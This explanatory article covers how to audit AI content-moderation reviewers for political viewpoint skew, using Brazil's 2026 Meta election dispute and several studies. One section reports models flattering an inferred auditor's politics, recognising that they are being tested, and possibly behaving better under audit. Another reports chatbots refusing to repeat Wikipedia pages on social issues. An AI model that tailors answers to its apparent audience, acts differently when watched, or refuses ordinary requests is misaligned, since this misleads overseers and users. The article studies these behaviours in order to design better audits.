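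Professional fact-checkers and politically balanced panels of ordinary people often agree on facts. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had both groups rate 207 news articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. The average rating from a small balanced panel matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. When both kinds of judge agree that one side's posts are less accurate, as Renault and colleagues found for Republican-leaning accounts on X, the difference is less likely to come from a slant among professional fact-checkers alone.

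Election officers and party-balanced panels are good at different things, however. An election officer knows where the polling station is, and a panel with five members from each party adds nothing to that. A panel has a better claim to decide whether a crude remark about immigrants amounts to an "attack", because the answer depends on how ordinary readers understand the word. But a panel balanced between two large parties can still miss some skew, because it has no seat for somebody who wants a parliament chosen by lottery, and both parties may dislike the same outsiders.

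A tester can calculate the error rates with each set of labels. If B's false-hold rate is higher under both, the finding is hard to dismiss. If the gap appears with only one set, it depends on the posts the judges labeled differently, and people can read and debate those posts directly.

A reviewer has the most freedom to favour a side on posts that split a panel five to five, so these posts are worth including in a test for skew. The tester can compare how often the reviewer holds back such posts from each viewpoint, without knowing the correct verdicts. If the panel was equally divided over both viewpoints' posts, a reviewer that holds back 60% of viewpoint A's posts and 30% of viewpoint B's is resolving doubt against A.

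These checks don't detect a slanted policy. If a rule bans calls for more immigration and allows calls for less, a reviewer can enforce it with equal error rates and still silence one side. The Republican-only ratings in the Twitter study have the same limit. They address the suspicion that liberals decided which news sites were bad, but they don't show that a platform was right to punish people for sharing low-quality news sites while tolerating some other bad behavior more common among their opponents. Someone who objects to the rule should take it up with the rule's owner. Calling the reviewer skewed would send engineers looking for a fault in a model that is enforcing the rule as written.

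### Brazil's 2026 presidential election

Brazil's electoral court is now trying to settle a dispute of this kind with very little of the data it needs. Flávio Bolsonaro narrowly led President Lula in the first round on 4 October. On 10 October, ahead of the 25 October runoff, Lula's campaign complained to the court that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and restrictions in its AI tools.

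On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta* (Morales, 2026) reports that a majority of the court's judges had backed the order by the next day. On 19 October, the court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Wallace reports that Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes.

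ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) reports that Meta denied bias and gave separate technical explanations for several incidents. One fault had frozen view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries, and another had disrupted ad creation for a day. A loophole involving first names and candidates' electoral numbers had briefly stopped some users from generating images of Lula, while users could still generate images of Bolsonaro for another day. Meta did not explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's channels to users, which the court had ruled illegal. In leaked messages reported by the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo*, staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been unable to boost certain posts, though Meta's engineers blamed system failures.

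These complaints concern quite different acts, and only some of them involve a reviewer's judgement of human speech.

| Complaint | What kind of act it is | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta took down supporters' accounts | Hold | Wrongful takedowns on each side, as a share of innocent accounts |
| Meta limited the sharing of Lula's posts | Reduced reach | Limits on comparable posts from both campaigns |
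| "Future prisoner" became "future president" | Translation error | The same comment with the candidates' names swapped |
| Users couldn't generate images of Lula | Refusal to create content | The same request for each candidate, on the same day |

After examining Meta's compliance, electoral prosecutors said the company had not supplied the required statistics on its AI tool or shown that it handled user reports equally. They also said the tools gave different responses depending on the candidate, for example in translation. They wrote that this made a "simple random failure" less credible, in a passage quoted by Correio do Brasil's *MPE indica que a Meta promoveu o desequilíbrio entre candidatos, no país* (2026).

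The prosecutors are right that five unrelated faults would rarely all hurt the same candidate by chance. If each fault were equally likely to hurt either candidate, this would happen only about 6% of the time. But Lula's campaign was looking for faults that hurt Lula, so its list would have looked the same if there had been ten faults, five hurting each candidate. Bolsonaro's complaint is a reason to want the full list.

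A fault can also be one-sided without being politically motivated. A filter that reacts to a particular combination of name and number will affect one candidate every time, whatever its programmers think of him. Under the definition used here, that would still be unequal treatment if the requests were comparable. Meta mostly denies intent, while the prosecutors point to the pattern of errors, so proving one side right wouldn't refute the other.

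Both sides have also relied on totals. On 6 November, Meta told the court that Bolsonaro had posted less often than Lula but reached more people per post, while Lula had reached more people overall. *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas* (Richter, 2026) reports Meta's argument that differences in reach aren't evidence of favouritism, since reach also depends on viewing time, likes and competition from other posts. Meta is right, for the same reason that 1,070 holds against 685 prove nothing. By the same reasoning, Lula's larger total audience doesn't show that Meta treated his posts fairly.

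The critics' counts have the same weakness. *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem* (Melo, 2026) reports a survey by the group CTRL+Z that found over 1,000 restrictions and bans on Meta's platforms in October. The survey gives no rate for either side. Some complaints came from outside both campaigns. *Brazil Newspaper Asks Court to Stop Meta* (Morales, 2026) reports that the newspaper *Estadão* said Meta had deleted 31 of its election posts from Instagram. This would fit a reviewer that was too quick to hold election coverage, whatever its viewpoint.

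On 10 November, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million) for giving it incomplete information. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (Richter, 2026) reports that the judge in charge of the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, complained of aggregated data, generic statements and documents in a foreign language. The fine is not a finding that Meta favoured anyone, and the investigation into favouritism continues, with no date for a final ruling.

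The court can't answer the question with aggregated data, because it has to compare individual posts. It needs a log of every restriction Meta placed in October on both campaigns and on a random sample of their supporters, with the rule applied, the start and end times, the penalty and any reversal. The log should also include user reports, because a campaign's opponents can trigger restrictions by mass-reporting its posts. The court also needs a random sample of the posts that Meta left alone. People chosen by both campaigns, along with independent election lawyers, could then label the posts without seeing what Meta had done.

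If Meta restricted comparable innocent posts from both sides at about the same rate, for about as long and with similar penalties, its account would be much more believable, even if Lula's side lost more posts in total. If innocent posts from Lula's side came down twice as often, Meta's systems were skewed, and Meta would still have to correct the skew even if the cause was technical. The court would need internal messages and the software's change history only in that second case, to find out whether anybody had intended the result.

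## How to test a reviewer for viewpoint skew, and what tests have found

Brazil's electoral court began looking for unequal treatment during an election, using whatever data Meta supplied. A platform can test for it before anyone complains by sending its reviewer posts that express opposing views but are otherwise alike, and comparing the verdicts. It can then check whether the reviewer's verdicts on real posts show the same pattern.

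### Settling the terms before the test

The auditor should first write down the policy text, the model version, the threshold, the viewpoints to compare and the smallest gap that would count as a problem. Someone who chooses these after seeing the verdicts can nearly always find a comparison that looks bad. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, an audit of a perfectly fair reviewer has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of the filters that developers apply to training data and chatbots, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports as real.

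Suppose the policy forbids intimidating election workers, and the auditor wants to compare how the reviewer treats supporters of two invented parties, the Reds and the Blues. The auditor should also include posts from people who support neither party, because a reviewer can treat Reds and Blues equally but be harsher on everyone else.

It also helps to run the same posts under more than one policy. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) asks models for a one-word verdict, remove or allow, and varies the instructions. One hate-speech policy removes only explicit dehumanisation, while a stricter one covers anything disrespectful and adds "When in doubt, remove." A reviewer that follows its instructions should hold far more posts under the strict policy, whichever party the posts support. If switching policies changes many verdicts on Blue posts but hardly any on comparable Red ones, the model may be applying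 its own standard to the Red posts.

### Pairs that match and pairs that only look alike

The simplest way to make a matched pair is to swap the party names in a post. Swapping Red and Blue turns "The Reds robbed us last time. We'll be outside the counting centre until they count every Blue vote" into a pro-Red post. Some pairs should break the policy, for instance by adding that the clerks "had better watch their backs", because a reviewer that held nothing would get a perfect score if every test post were allowed.

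The innocent pairs should include posts that swear at the other party and posts that quote a threat to condemn it, because reviewers get these kinds of speech wrong. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the tweets that automated tools scored as most hateful were offensive but did not attack a protected group. The tools also misjudged tweets that quoted hate.

Swapping names doesn't always produce an equivalent post. "The Red candidate is a convicted fraudster" may be true while the same sentence about the Blue candidate is false, so a reviewer enforcing a rule against false claims should treat them differently. A slogan may be an ordinary chant for one party and the motto of a violent group for the other. "Nurses are great people" and "Klan members are great people" differ only in the group they name, but a policy against praising hate groups forbids only the second.

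If a test uses different kinds of statements for different groups, that alone can create an apparent gap in how a reviewer treats them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on the statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When every group got the same wording, the gaps in wrongful flags shrank towards zero, while the gaps in missed hate remained. Flagging a reclaimed slur is still a mistake, but not one caused by the mere mention of Black people.

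Swapped pairs give the auditor the most control but can sound artificial, because real Reds and Blues have different grievances and jokes. The auditor can also use natural pairs, which are real posts from each side matched on topic, tone, target and length. These are more realistic but never match perfectly. A gap that appears in both kinds of pair is much less likely to result from artificial wording or imperfect matching.

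### Labels from a balanced panel

Only people can settle whether the two texts in a pair are equivalent. Equal numbers of Red and Blue supporters should judge which elements of the rule each text meets, without seeing its partner or the reviewer's verdict. If most raters from both parties give the two texts the same label, the pair goes into the main test. The auditor should report the other pairs separately rather than discard them, because skew can most easily affect a reviewer's verdicts on disputed posts.

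A politically balanced panel can still be skewed in other ways. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to 102,463 comments. They compared people who judged the same comments and controlled for political affiliation. The estimated chance of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. For Asian respondents it was 39%, the highest of any racial group.

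Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. Teams that were 10% men removed 22.5% of what women found toxic, while teams that were 90% men removed 12%. A team that matched the US population still protected Black, lesbian, gay and bisexual users least. The respondents said what they personally wanted removed and weren't applying a platform's rules, so a clear policy might narrow these differences. An auditor can check for them by recalculating the error rates with each group's labels.

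A language model is a poor substitute for the panel. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models judge the political neutrality of 1,394 pairs of encyclopedia articles and found that the results varied materially with the choice of judge. If the judge and the reviewer learned the same slant in training, the audit may not detect it.

### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose the reviewer's true false-hold rate is 4% for Reds and 3% for Blues. Auditors commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (its significance level). These choices give the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of innocent posts needed on each side:

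*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300.

The audit therefore needs about 10,600 innocent posts in total. With only 300 posts from each side, the reviewer would hold about 12 Red posts and 9 Blue ones, a difference that often arises by chance.

Matched pairs can reduce this number because much of the variation between verdicts has nothing to do with party. Some posts are angry or oddly worded, and the reviewer holds both versions. These pairs don't help to show which party it treats worse. Only pairs with different verdicts do, and if they make up a share *d* of all pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly

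*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (0.04 − 0.03)².

If *d* is 2%, about 1,570 pairs are enough. A typical result would look like this:

| | Blue version held | Blue version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Red version held | 39 | 24 |
| Red version passed | 8 | 1,499 |

The reviewer held 63 Red versions (4%) and 47 Blue ones (3%). Its verdicts differed on 32 pairs: it held only the Red version in 24 and only the Blue version in 8. A reviewer with no skew would be equally likely to hold either version in each of these pairs, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, the share of pairs with different verdicts (*d*) would be about 6.8% and the audit would need about 5,300 pairs, so pairing reduces the work only when the two texts have a lot in common.

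By the same formula, an auditor needs about 1,100 violations per side to distinguish a false-pass rate of 25% from one of 20%. If 1% of posts break the policy, the auditor would have to label roughly 110,000 random posts from each side to find that many, which is a good reason to write pairs of violating posts for the test.

The auditor should run each text several times in separate sessions, in random order, because a reviewer's answers may vary. But judging 530 posts ten times each isn't the same as judging 5,300 posts once, because the runs repeat the quirks of the same 530 posts. Similarly, a thousand sentences made from one template share that template's quirks. To account for this, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* draws its repeated samples by document, keeping each document's sentences together. An audit can likewise keep together the texts from each template or pair.

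Unequal escalation is skew, just as unequal holds are, so the auditor should count every combination of pass, hold, escalate and abstain, and record which viewpoint received which decision.

### Checking real posts

Test pairs show how the reviewer responds to a controlled change, but not how often that response matters on the platform. To measure that, the auditor needs random samples of real posts, including posts the reviewer passed. In the earlier example of a million posts, 1,000 of the 971,200 passed posts broke the policy, so a random sample of 10,000 passed posts would contain only about ten violations. The auditor would do better to sample doubtful posts at a higher rate. If people check one in ten of the passed posts that the reviewer scored above 20% and one in 1,000 of the rest, each violation they find counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

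Testing for skew also requires labelling each post by political side. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that the model Llama 3.3 70B did this with 98% accuracy on a collection of paired left- and right-leaning statements, but only 84.5% on statements derived from a Pew Research Center survey of Trump and Harris supporters. If a model mislabels 15.5% of each side's posts, and the sides are equally large, false-hold rates of 4% and 3% will look like 3.8% and 3.2%, and the audit will need about twice as many posts to detect the difference. Mislabelling of this kind usually hides skew, so an operator shouldn't take a small gap as reassurance until people have checked the labels.

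Results also vary by topic. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) classed 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 18.9% of left-leaning posts as toxic, but left-leaning posts had higher average toxicity scores on the economy, healthcare and gun policy. The two sides may also write about different topics, so the auditor should compare posts within each topic before combining the results.

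If a model also chooses which posts to recommend, those choices need a separate audit, because a reviewer could hold back equal shares of both sides' innocent posts while the recommendation system showed one side to fewer people. *Polarization by Default* (2026) found that models choosing posts from X over-represented left-leaning content, although right-leaning content was the largest group in the pool.

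Outsiders can run part of this audit by posting pairs from test accounts, much as researchers did on private streams when they audited Twitch's AutoMod. But outsiders can't draw a random sample of everything the reviewer let through, so the platform has to give them one.

### Political personas barely changed accuracy

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether giving a model a political persona changes which content it classifies as hateful. They had six open models answer the 62-question Political Compass Test in the role of each of 200,000 synthetic personas. The test places a person on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they picked 400 extreme personas, either 100 from each corner of the grid formed by the two scales or 200 from each end of the economic scale. In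 those roles, three text models judged 10,000 texts and three models that can read images judged 458 memes.

Accuracy hardly changed for most models. Averaged across the corner personas, it rose from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small image model, which fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

These averages don't show that the kind of mistake also changes. The table compares two corners for Llama-3.1-70B. The last row follows from the study's other published figures.

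| | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Texts flagged | 31.5% | 36.7% |
| Hateful texts missed | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| Harmless texts flagged | about 20% | about 24% |

The libertarian-left personas missed fewer hateful texts but flagged more harmless ones. These differences nearly cancelled out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point. A platform that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice that its reviewer had become stricter.

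The personas also took sides. Civelli and colleagues gave the text models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of them labelled hateful. These are the shares that Llama-3.1-70B flagged:

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

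Personas on each side caught more of the attacks on their own side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, but in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the left-wing personas flagged more posts regardless of the target. Because every post in this test was hateful, it could measure only missed violations, not whether the personas would also hold more of their opponents' innocent posts.

Few platforms would tell a reviewer to act like a political extremist, so these numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary prompt. They also don't measure which way a model leans without a persona. In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, warns of an "underlying risk" that models will lean towards certain perspectives. The experiment shows only that a prompt can make them lean.

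It still matters for deployed reviewers, because platforms assign them roles. The advertising company described earlier told its reviewer to act as a chief marketing officer. Before adding such an instruction, a platform can run its matched pairs with and without it.

How much a persona matters depends on the model. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared models with heavy safety training to "uncensored" models with little. The models with more safety training detected hate speech more accurately (69.0% versus 64.1%), and political personas influenced them less.

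### Seven systems disagree about the same sentences

A platform can also get different verdicts by switching suppliers. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, added one of 55 hateful phrases, and sometimes ended with a call for exclusion or harm. The groups included races, religions, political camps and hobbies. Other sentences said neutral or kind things about the groups. Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1 for hate speech. Two were companies' dedicated moderation services, four were general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one was Google's Perspective.

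Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Mistral's and OpenAI's average scores differed much more for hateful sentences about "woke people" (0.94 and 0.42) than for those about Christians (0.97 and 0.81).

The same score can lead to different decisions because services use different thresholds. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40, while Mistral's flagged only scores above 0.629. A sentence that scored 0.5 on both would therefore count as hate speech for OpenAI but not for Mistral.

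The services' scores differed more on the positive sentences. Mistral's service scored positive statements about Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. Fasching and Lelkes treat high scores like Mistral's as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want them. Judging which service was wrong therefore requires a written policy.

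The same applies to most of the disagreements. The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see each model's default standard. Their results are good evidence that two platforms relying on suppliers' default settings can treat identical words differently, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer with a detailed policy. They also concern the people a sentence attacks, so they don't measure whether a reviewer is stricter with Christian or progressive authors. The sentences all came from English templates, and newer versions have replaced several of the models.

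Before a platform changes suppliers, it should run the old and new systems on the same posts under its own policy. Where they disagree, the panel can judge which verdict fits the rule.

### Adapting Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that already uses matched pairs, though for a chatbot's own answers. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican healthcare policy. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each pair of answers for three things:

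- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
- acknowledgement of opposing views;
- refusals.

In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of judgements, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, according to the paper's appendix. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers in which one was polite but never did what the user asked, while Claude marked the pair down. Anthropic has since begun working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models treat free expression.

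A high score doesn't show that a model would review posts fairly. In the Oversight Board's study, the gap in refusals disappeared when the kind of request changed, so a chatbot that is even-handed when writing essays may not be when judging other people's posts. An auditor would have to change the test in several ways to use it on reviewers.

The prompts would become finished posts written by people, along with the platform's policy. The reviewer would output an action, so the auditor could count verdicts instead of using a model to grade prose. Each post would need a label from the panel, because a reviewer can treat both sides equally and still be wrong. For example, a reviewer that holds both innocent versions of a post is even-handed but has made two false holds.

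The auditor would also record which party each difference hurt, because a score of 95% on 1,350 pairs doesn't show whether the 68 or so failures split evenly between the parties or all hurt the Reds.

A test for viewpoint skew must keep refusals and other non-answers in its results. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and randomly assigned the user's politics. On abortion, Claude gave its position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else. An auditor who threw out the refusals would have missed that difference. When the AI is reviewing posts, the test must keep escalations and abstentions for the same reason.

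### When the reviewer guesses who is asking

A model may change its answers depending on who appears to be testing it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models political survey questions and changed only how the asker introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

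The result may be lopsided because the models already assumed a left-leaning audience. On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When the person gave no introduction, the models picked the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time. The models' own answers also started well to the left, which left less room to shift further that way. The models that leaned furthest left at first moved furthest right for the conservative, which would be odd if they held fixed opinions.

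These were the models' own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a reviewer's verdicts would change in the same way. An auditor can test this by repeating the matched pairs with the same policy but a different opening line. One version could say that a conservative newspaper owns the platform, another that a progressive charity does, and a third could use the platform's real prompt. If the verdicts change, the model is adapting to the platform's apparent owner. Mentioning the author's politics in a post may have a similar effect, and the auditor can vary that too.

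Models can also detect that they are being tested. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The answers barely changed when the introduction openly came from an academic auditor, perhaps because the models were already answering as if to one.

A reviewer that detects an audit might be more careful than usual. An audit made up of paired template sentences, all about politics, would be easy to detect. The auditor should send test posts through the normal queue without publishing them, with the usual formatting and surrounding conversation, mixed among posts about topics such as football and recipes. If the gap between parties is small in the test but large on comparable real posts, the test result isn't a good guide to the reviewer's normal behaviour.

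Appeals can't replace this check, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. If a Red campaign group urges its members to appeal, the platform may reverse far more decisions for the Reds even though the reviewer made the same number of mistakes about each party.

### Changes that nobody announces

An audit shows how a model behaves on the day of the test. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to track how that behavior changes over time. About every two weeks, it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records refusals. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation service every week.

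Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20%, though this increase came from just two pages. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues point to the news at the time, including a Texas bill on abortion pills, but say they can only speculate about the cause.

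They therefore reran some pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. It never refused a page about skilled workers. It openly refused the page on abortion 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular checks. A single run can miss a problem that occurs three times out of four, so an auditor who sees a jump should repeat the test before calling it a change.

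Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is different from holding a person's post. The moderation service is more like a reviewer than the chatbots are, because it classifies text that people have written. It flagged 2.4% of the pages, usually for violence. One flagged page described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Unlike the chatbots' results, the service's results stayed the same between public updates.

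Averages can also hide a change between versions. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones, even though its average position had stayed flat. A platform should rerun a fixed set of pairs on a schedule and whenever the model, prompt or policy changes, and report each party's results separately.

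### What an operator should publish

An operator could publish the following for each reporting period:

- the policy, the model version, the thresholds, and the date of every change to them or to the prompt;
- for each viewpoint, how many posts the reviewer judged, and the shares it passed, held, limited, escalated and abstained on;
- the false-hold and false-pass rates for each viewpoint, with the number of labelled posts and a margin of error;
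- the share of each side's innocent posts that waited for a person, and the hours hidden per 1,000 innocent posts;
- the number of matched pairs tested, how many got different verdicts and in which direction, and how many the panel judged not to be equivalent;
- who the raters were, how often they agreed, and whether any gap remains when only one party's raters supply the labels;
- the same results for the previous version of the reviewer.

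The operator should publish some of the test pairs so that outsiders can dispute whether the items in each pair match. It should keep the rest private, because a developer could train a model to pass the published ones.

The margin of error matters most when the operator is small. With 5,300 innocent posts per side and false-hold rates of 4% for the Reds and 3% for the Blues, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points against the Reds. With 300 posts per side, it runs from 3.9 points against the Reds to 1.9 points against the Blues. An operator with so few posts can't honestly announce that it found no skew, but it can publish the interval and add to the sample next time.
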